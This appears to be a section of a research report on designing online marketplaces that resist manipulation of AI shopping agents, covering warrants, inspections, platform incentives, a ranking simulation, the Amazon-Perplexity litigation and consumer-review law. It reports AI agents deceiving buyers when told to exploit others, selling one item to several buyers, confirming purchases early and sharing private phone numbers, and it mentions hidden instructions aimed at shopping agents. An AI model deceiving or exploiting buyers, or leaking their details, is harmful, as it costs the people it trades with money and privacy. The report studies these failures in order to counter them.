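*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper by Mehta, Nichols, Mazar and Van Alstyne, tests warrants on 250 people in the US. Half shopped in a market with only ratings, and half in one that also had warrants. In each of seven rounds, a buyer saw products from seven automated sellers and could buy up to three. The sellers followed scripts. One was always honest and warranted every claim, one always cheated, and one sold good products for two rounds before it began to cheat.

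A good product cost 6 units of the game's money to make and sold for 10, or 12 with a warrant. A bad one cost 2 to make. The stake was 8, so a seller who sold a bad product with a false warrant and lost the challenge still made 2, compared with 6 for an honest warranted sale. The stake made honesty more profitable than getting caught lying, but it was too small to satisfy the paper's own formula, which requires that a caught liar lose money.

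Buyers clearly valued the warrants. The paper's estimates imply that the average product made its first sale in round 5.1 of the ratings-only market. In the market with warrants, the average first sale came in round 3.2 for warranted products and round 6.6 for unwarranted ones, so warranted products gained partly at the expense of unwarranted ones. Among products with no net ratings, unwarranted ones sold half as many units as similar products in the ratings-only market. An honest seller who couldn't afford the stake would lose sales in the same way.

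The paper describes warrants as nearly twice as effective as reputation, but this compares a warrant with just one more positive rating. Two more positive ratings would have raised sales slightly more than a warrant did.

Warrants left buyers worse off, unlike in TruthMarketTwin. Warranted products cost 20% more while buyers' budgets stayed the same, so total sales fell by 11.4%. Some buyers also challenged true claims, hoping to win the stake, and lost the fee. In TruthMarketTwin, a warrant added nothing to the price. Whether buyers benefit therefore depends partly on how much sellers charge for a warrant.

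A scripted seller can't decide to become honest, so this experiment shows how people respond to warrants, not how sellers do. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports on an experiment of the same size, which it describes as a test of deception by AI agents, and reports that staked claims limited the deception. *A Market-Based Approach to Combat Misinformation* (Nichols, 2025) provides evidence that accountability changes what people say. In three large studies, people shared higher-quality news when they could take financial responsibility for its accuracy.

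### An inspection that mostly repeated the listing

Inspecting an item before paying can prevent the harm that a warrant compensates for. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which buyers could inspect an item at a meetup before confirming the purchase. It first ran three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days. Five models then took turns controlling 20 of the agents for another week, with ordinary instructions, with deadlines, or with instructions to exploit other traders.

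The inspection tool returned a quality score stored with the listing. If the seller had listed an item it didn't own, the simulator generated a score that matched the advertised condition. The result agreed with the listing in all but 39 of 16,396 inspections. In the markets with exploitative sellers, inspections showed a worse condition than advertised in 38 deals, and buyers cancelled 31 of them.

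The researchers rescored the completed deals to estimate what a real inspection would achieve. They assumed any buyer who had used the tool would have noticed a missing item or an overstated condition and refused to buy.

| | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' deals completed with a missing or overstated item | 15% | 33% |
| Average weekly earnings, as recorded | $20.19 | $32.80 |
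| Average weekly earnings, with real inspection | $17.65 | $18.18 |

Real inspection would have cut the average gain from cheating from $12.60 a week to 53 cents, which is indistinguishable from zero. The $12.60 figure depends on leaving out a few items with implausibly high costs. The rescoring that produced the 53-cent figure assumes that sellers wouldn't adapt, but they could have avoided inspection by shipping their goods. All 14 of the tested sellers' bad deals that survived the rescoring were shipped.

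Models also differed in how far they followed the instructions to cheat. The share of bad deals rose from 14% to 55% when GPT-5.4 was selling, but only from 13% to 16% with GPT-5.5.

Agents also failed in ways that had little to do with false descriptions. Under ordinary instructions, 126 of the 141 bad deals involved an item the seller had already sold to someone else. All five models tried to promise one item to several buyers. These attempts rose from 71 to 107 when the agents had deadlines, partly because the agents made about a third more deals. Agents also confirmed purchases before inspection or delivery and shared private details such as phone numbers.

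An inspection catches a double sale only after the second buyer has turned up. The simulated platform didn't reserve an item when its seller accepted an offer. Reserving items would probably have prevented most double sales more cheaply than any inspection or stake. The platform could also have blocked early confirmations.

### What a platform can check itself

Digital products are the easiest to check. Tang and colleagues propose that platforms publish records of what each tool returns, which they can easily produce by running the tools.

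To test physical products, the platform should buy samples anonymously through ordinary orders, because a seller who chooses the sample can send a better bottle than customers get. In the second section's example, a $2,000 penalty deterred false claims only if the platform caught at least a third of the sellers making them, so testing a third of listings at random would be enough if the tests were reliable. If each test cost $100, the platform would spend an average of about $33 per listing. That is about 3 cents an order for a bottle with 1,000 orders and 83 cents an order for one with 40.

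Purchase records and return rates cost less because the platform already has them, but they provide weaker evidence about any one claim. A badge based on them can still be useful. *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (American Marketing Association, 2026) describes a marketplace that began awarding its badge on objective criteria. Buyers valued the badge more in markets where those criteria mattered more to their experience. The researchers warn that tailoring the criteria to each category would make the badge more relevant but less clear, and would complicate matters for sellers who operate in several categories.

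A money-back guarantee works like a warrant with the price as the stake. If a refund costs the seller the full $25, the returned bottle is worthless, and buyers of the sound bottle claim no refunds, then the warping bottle earns less than the sound one when over 16% of its buyers claim refunds, and it loses money when over 56% do. If the platform pays the refunds, buyers are protected but the seller has no reason to stop lying.

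Evidence from real markets offers some support for guarantees. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* cites *Reputation and Regulations* (2016), a study of eBay by Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, as evidence that enforced buyer protection can improve welfare compared with reputation alone. Truth on the Market's *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* reports that firms offering guarantees often gain substantial business, though this may be partly because better firms are more willing to offer guarantees.

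### What honest sellers and buyers pay

A warrant ties up money until buyers have had time to discover a lie. Suppose a seller of sound bottles sells 40 a week, stakes $13.33 on each and gets each stake back after 60 days. About $4,600 is then tied up at any time, which is more than 11 weeks of profit. At 10% annual interest this costs only 22 cents a bottle, so the main problem is raising the money. If the stake has to rise to $66.67 because few buyers challenge, nearly $23,000 is tied up.

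New sellers would struggle most to pay a deposit, although they also most need another way to earn trust. The platform could instead hold back part of each payment, but the seller would still have to pay for materials in the meantime. TruthMarketTwin doesn't include this cost, because its sellers paid the stake only after losing a challenge.

Disputes also cost money. Neither warrant experiment counted the cost of reaching a verdict, and a human ruling could easily cost more than a $13.33 stake. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents make contracts cheaper to enforce. A buyer's agent could file challenges as well as complaints. If a claim covers every bottle of the same model, one laboratory test could settle hundreds of disputes.

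Cheaper challenges would also attract people who make false challenges to win the stake. If a false challenge succeeds 5% of the time, it wins an average of 67 cents from a $13.33 stake, so a $1 fee makes it unprofitable. With a $66.67 stake, the average rises to $3.33, so the fee would have to be higher than that. Buyers who were actually misled should still be willing to pay, since they are much more likely to win, but some will not risk more money after buying a disappointing bottle.

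Some claims can't support a warrant. No test can settle whether "serious hikers trust" a bottle, and a claim that it lasts ten years would tie up the stake for a decade. A platform could accept warrants only for claims that name a test, a threshold and a deadline, such as "survives 100 dishwasher cycles within a year". Sellers could still warrant something trivial, such as the colour of the lid, and hope the badge makes the whole listing look trustworthy. A buyer agent should therefore treat a warrant as evidence only for the claim it covers.

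## Will platforms and regulators choose the resistant designs?

Platforms and regulators will probably choose the resistant designs only in part. A platform can do more than anyone else to limit manipulation, but it also earns commission on misleading sales, and honest sellers bear most of the cost. US and UK regulators can impose fines large enough to deter small cheats, but they have brought few cases about reviews, and those cases were about misleading people rather than agents.

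### What a platform earns from a misleading sale

At the 8% commission used earlier, a platform earns $2 on a $25 water bottle whether or not the bottle warps in the dishwasher. If the shopper would otherwise have bought the sound bottle, the seller's lie earns the platform nothing extra. The platform profits when the lie produces an extra sale, or when the dishonest seller buys more advertising, which it can afford because it makes $4 more per bottle. The platform also earns $2 whenever a paid reviewer buys a bottle to praise it.

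But misled shoppers may leave. Suppose, using invented figures, that the warping bottle's seller pays $1 more per sale for a good position, and that a typical shopper brings the platform $40 a year. The platform then profits from tolerating the lie if fewer than one in 40 misled shoppers takes a year's shopping elsewhere. Shoppers won't leave if they never discover the lie or have nowhere else to shop. A buyer agent that compares several shops could make leaving easier by avoiding shops whose goods its users keep returning.

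A platform's interest in keeping buyers happy also gives it little reason to protect honest sellers. Gandhi and colleagues simulated a market in which buyers bore only about a fifth of the harm from fake reviews and honest sellers bore the rest.

Some shops allegedly manipulate content themselves. In *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, D'Innocenzio (2026) reports that the fashion retailer Shein settled claims that it had misled shoppers about delivery times, reviews and the origin of its cotton. The order forbids Shein from suppressing negative reviews. Shein admitted no liability and disputes parts of the account.

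Platforms also act against manipulation. Amazon and Trustpilot, for example, have deleted fake reviews, but the deletions don't show that they acted out of fear of losing shoppers. Advertisers give platforms a clearer motive. Amazon has complained that AI-generated traffic forces it to filter out fraudulent ad views before it charges advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

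### A simulated platform and its sellers

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulates a platform and six sellers that each learn to exploit a buyer agent's biases. "Vertical" means that they operate at different levels of the market, and "tacit" that they never communicate. The simulation, published in January 2026, runs for 20,000 rounds:

1. The platform decides how far its ranking depends on quality and how far on sellers' bids. It also chooses which product gets a badge and whether to add a decoy, an option that makes another product look better.
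2. Each seller decides how aggressively to optimize its description and how much to bid. Prices stay fixed.
3. The agent gives each product a score based on quality, price, position, badges and persuasive text, and tends to pick products with high scores. It is a formula, not a language model.
4. The platform and sellers learn by trial and error which choices earn them most.

Buyers' gain is the quality of the chosen product minus its price. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

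| Who learns | Buyers' gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: quality ranking, honest text | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

The actual loss was more than twice the 17.4% that the two effects would add up to if they were independent. It would be hard to challenge under competition law, because a collusion case normally requires evidence of coordination, and here there is none.

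The difference arises because manipulation helps buyers under a quality ranking and can hurt them when sellers buy their positions. Affonso says buyers benefit because sellers of better products earn more per sale and can invest more in their text. But the paper's profit formula includes no cost for manipulation. A more likely explanation is that persuasive text works best near the top of the list, where a quality ranking puts the best products.

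Affonso also held the ranking rule fixed and let only the sellers learn. Their manipulation still helped buyers when bids had 67% of the weight, but cut buyers' gain by 69% when bids had 100%. Affonso calls this a binary switch, though the experiment didn't test any weights in between. If the result holds in real markets, a platform could sell some influence over its ranking without making manipulation more harmful, as long as quality still counted.

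### Does the calibration support the result?

Affonso set the agent's biases using published measurements, including some from ACES, the mock shop described earlier. The next table compares the simulated agent with the three models tested in ACES, after converting the ACES results to changes in the score.

| Change | Simulated agent | Models in ACES |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the page | +0.9, or +1.3 in first place | +0.4 to +1.2 |
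| Badge such as "Overall Pick" | +1.2 | +0.8 to +1.9 |
| "Sponsored" label | −0.35 | −0.1 to −0.3 |
| Rewritten description | up to +1.5 | about +0.35 on average |
| Better quality | +0.1 from worst product to best | +0.5 to +0.8 for a tenth of a star |

The simulated agent's position and badge effects are realistic for 2025 models, although newer agents seem less sensitive to position. Its weight on quality is too low to be realistic. The ACES models responded at least four times as strongly to a tenth of a star in rating as the simulated agent does to the whole quality gap between the worst product and the best. Affonso reports that the extra harm persisted when the weight on quality was quadrupled, but even then the whole gap had a smaller effect than a tenth of a star had in ACES.

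An agent that gives quality little weight depends on the platform to direct it to good products. With an unbiased agent, the extra harm from joint learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. But if we set the biases to zero in the published formula and leave the other weights unchanged, the agent chooses almost at random and buyers gain about 0.14, less than the 0.191 they get when the platform and sellers both exploit the agent. Removing biases therefore helps buyers only if the agent can also judge quality.

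Another problem is that the simulated platform's only income is the winning seller's bid. It earns no commission on sales, and shoppers never leave. Nothing in the model could make the platform protect buyers, so we can't use it to predict whether a real platform would. In the platform-only runs, the sellers also bid nothing, so by the published formula the platform earns nothing whatever it does and has nothing to learn from. If that formula is complete, the 27% loss comes from more or less arbitrary rankings, and the comparison with 17.4% means little.

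The headline loss is also the largest across the five market sizes tested. In the other four, with 4, 10, 18 and 36 sellers, buyers lost between 17% and 30%. The simulation is good evidence that a platform's ranking rule affects how much sellers' manipulation harms buyers, but its percentages are not estimates for real shops.

### An agent from the shop or an independent one

A shop's own agent can draw on the shop's records, but the shop also takes money from sellers. An independent agent doesn't depend on that shop's advertising, but it sees little more than the shopper does. According to a court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, takes screenshots of the shopper's view of Amazon and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

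A chatbot that is independent of the shop may also fail to serve the shopper's interests. Zac and Gal found that people spent more when they used ChatGPT or Gemini than when they used normal search, even when the chatbot had no instructions to push expensive items. They spent more despite trusting the chatbots less than search. The chatbots drew attention to established brands, but the products people bought were not rated higher than those bought through search. Zac and Gal note that chatbot companies are experimenting with ads, and suggest considering a legal duty for these companies to act in their users' interests.

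Affonso proposes barring any company from running a marketplace, its ranking and an affiliated shopping agent all at once. This would remove a conflict of interest, but the agent would lose access to return records unless the marketplace had to share them.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Independent agents also need access to shops. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store before Perplexity released Comet. Perplexity declined to label its agent's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

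On March 9, 2026, a district court sided with Amazon against Perplexity, reasoning that shoppers' permission did not replace Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the resulting ban on Perplexity's AI agents on August 4. It found that the shopper, with the tool's help, is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The institute had filed a brief opposing Amazon's reading of the law. On September 10, the court rejected a further request from Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

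The case has returned to the lower court. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* notes that the August ruling applies only to the facts now before the court and sets no general principle for AI agents. The ruling also doesn't require shops to admit them, and Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant in September.

Labelling agents has drawbacks for shoppers. A shop that can recognise an agent can block it or show it different text from what people see. An unlabelled agent is harder to target with special text, but the shop can't separate its visits from human ones when billing advertisers.

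### What the law covers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* in August 2024, and it took effect that October. The rule bans buying or selling fake reviews and paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. It also bans undisclosed reviews by insiders, company-run sites that pose as independent review sites, review suppression, and fake signs of social media influence (National Law Review, *Seeing Stars*, 2026). Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation (KJK, *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement*, 2026).

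These bans apply regardless of who reads the content, so they cover fake reviews written to sway an agent. The ban on fake independent sites may also cover one of the most effective tricks in Wen and colleagues' experiment, a seller's page disguised as an independent buyer's guide. But the rule doesn't cover a false dishwasher claim in a seller's own listing, which falls under the FTC's older, general power to act against deceptive practices. Hidden instructions to an AI agent are a harder case, because they may contain no false statement and no shopper reads them. The FTC could argue that they deceive the shopper through the agent, but it didn't test that argument in its 2026 review cases.

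In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fine companies without first going to court. Fines can reach 10% of annual global turnover (Lewis Silkin, *Agentic AI and consumer law*, 2026). *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) says the CMA expects businesses that host reviews to have effective systems for preventing misleading ones. This puts pressure on platforms as well as on sellers who cheat.

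The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) advises businesses on agents they use themselves, for example to recommend products or process refunds. When Meta launched Muse in the UK on November 24, the CMA (2026) also addressed agents that work for shoppers, stating that suppliers must explain the agents' risks and limitations and design them around customers' interests. Meta made its terms fairer after talks with the regulator. The suppliers' duties might apply to a company whose agent is easily fooled, but the statement does not specify how well an agent must resist manipulation.

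The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended in 2019, bans fake reviews, claims made without reasonable checks that reviews come from real customers, and undisclosed payments for higher positions in search results. Disclosure may do little to protect agents, though, since "Sponsored" labels only slightly reduced sales in ACES. For other misleading practices, the test is generally whether they would deceive the average consumer. That test easily covers false claims that people can also read. For text that only a machine reads, a court would have to decide whether deceiving a shopper's agent counts as deceiving the shopper.

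### Actual cases and penalties

The FTC started with warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. Its first case under the rule came in April 2026, against TruHeight, which claimed its supplements would make children taller. The complaint alleged that employees and vendors wrote reviews, that customers received free products or discounts for five-star reviews, and that bots ran fake social media profiles. Truth in Advertising's *FTC Takes TruHeight’s Growth Claims Down a Few Pegs* refers to thousands of reviews fabricated by employees or AI chatbots. The FTC's final order imposes a $4 million judgment, but TruHeight and its two principals have to pay only $750,000 because they can't afford the rest.

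In May, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service over fake five-star reviews for local repair firms that didn't exist. The complaint seeks civil penalties under the Consumer Reviews Rule, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. The US has also penalised a marketplace, Temu, for failing to help buyers identify sellers. The law in that case requires marketplaces to disclose who their high-volume sellers are and give shoppers a way to report suspicious activity, according to the Justice Department's *Temu Agrees to $2M Civil Penalty and Injunction*.

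UK enforcement has moved faster on pricing than on reviews. Cochrane counted seven settled cases and over £11.8 million in fines between April and mid-October 2026. But the CMA's five investigations into reviews, including those into the food delivery company Just Eat and the review service Feefo, were still open. One of the pricing fines was reduced from £1.2 million to £0.7 million because the company settled, according to Marks Electrical's *Conclusion of CMA Investigation*.

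### What chance of being caught would deter a seller?

A penalty deters a purely profit-driven seller if the chance of being caught exceeds the gain divided by the penalty. The fake-review campaign for the warping bottle gained its seller $513 before any penalty. Now suppose manipulation sells 5,000 extra units of TruHeight's $120 bundle at a profit of $60 each, a figure invented for this example. The gain would be $300,000. The table shows how likely getting caught must be to deter each seller.

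| Penalty | Bottle seller | Supplement seller |
|---|---|---|
| $750,000, the amount TruHeight has to pay | 0.07% | 40% |
| $4 million, the full judgment | 0.01% | 7.5% |

TruHeight's penalty also covers unsupported health claims, so it might have been smaller for reviews alone. But the rule allows far larger fines. The flat-sharing service Roomster allegedly bought over 20,000 reviews from a single supplier, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC and Six States Announce Settlement Over Fake Reviews and Claims*. If each review counted as a violation, the maximum total fine under current limits would exceed $1 billion.

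A 0.07% chance means about one case for every 1,500 campaigns. If one in ten requests in the Facebook groups that He and colleagues watched led to a review, the groups could supply about 24,000 campaigns of 20 reviews a year. The FTC would then have to win around 16 cases a year to deter such sellers. It brought its first two cases under the rule about a year and a half after the rule took effect.

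Small sellers also can't pay $750,000. If the bottle's seller has only $5,000 to lose, the chance of being caught has to be about 10% to deter them. A seller abroad with a new account may expect to pay nothing, and then even certain detection wouldn't deter them.

Platforms catch cheats much more often than regulators do. If Amazon told a regulator about every seller whose product it removed, and the regulator collected a fine from each one, the $41,000 penalty calculated earlier would be enough to deter the bottle's seller. To deter sellers who can't pay that much, the platform would have to catch more of them or withhold money from their sales.
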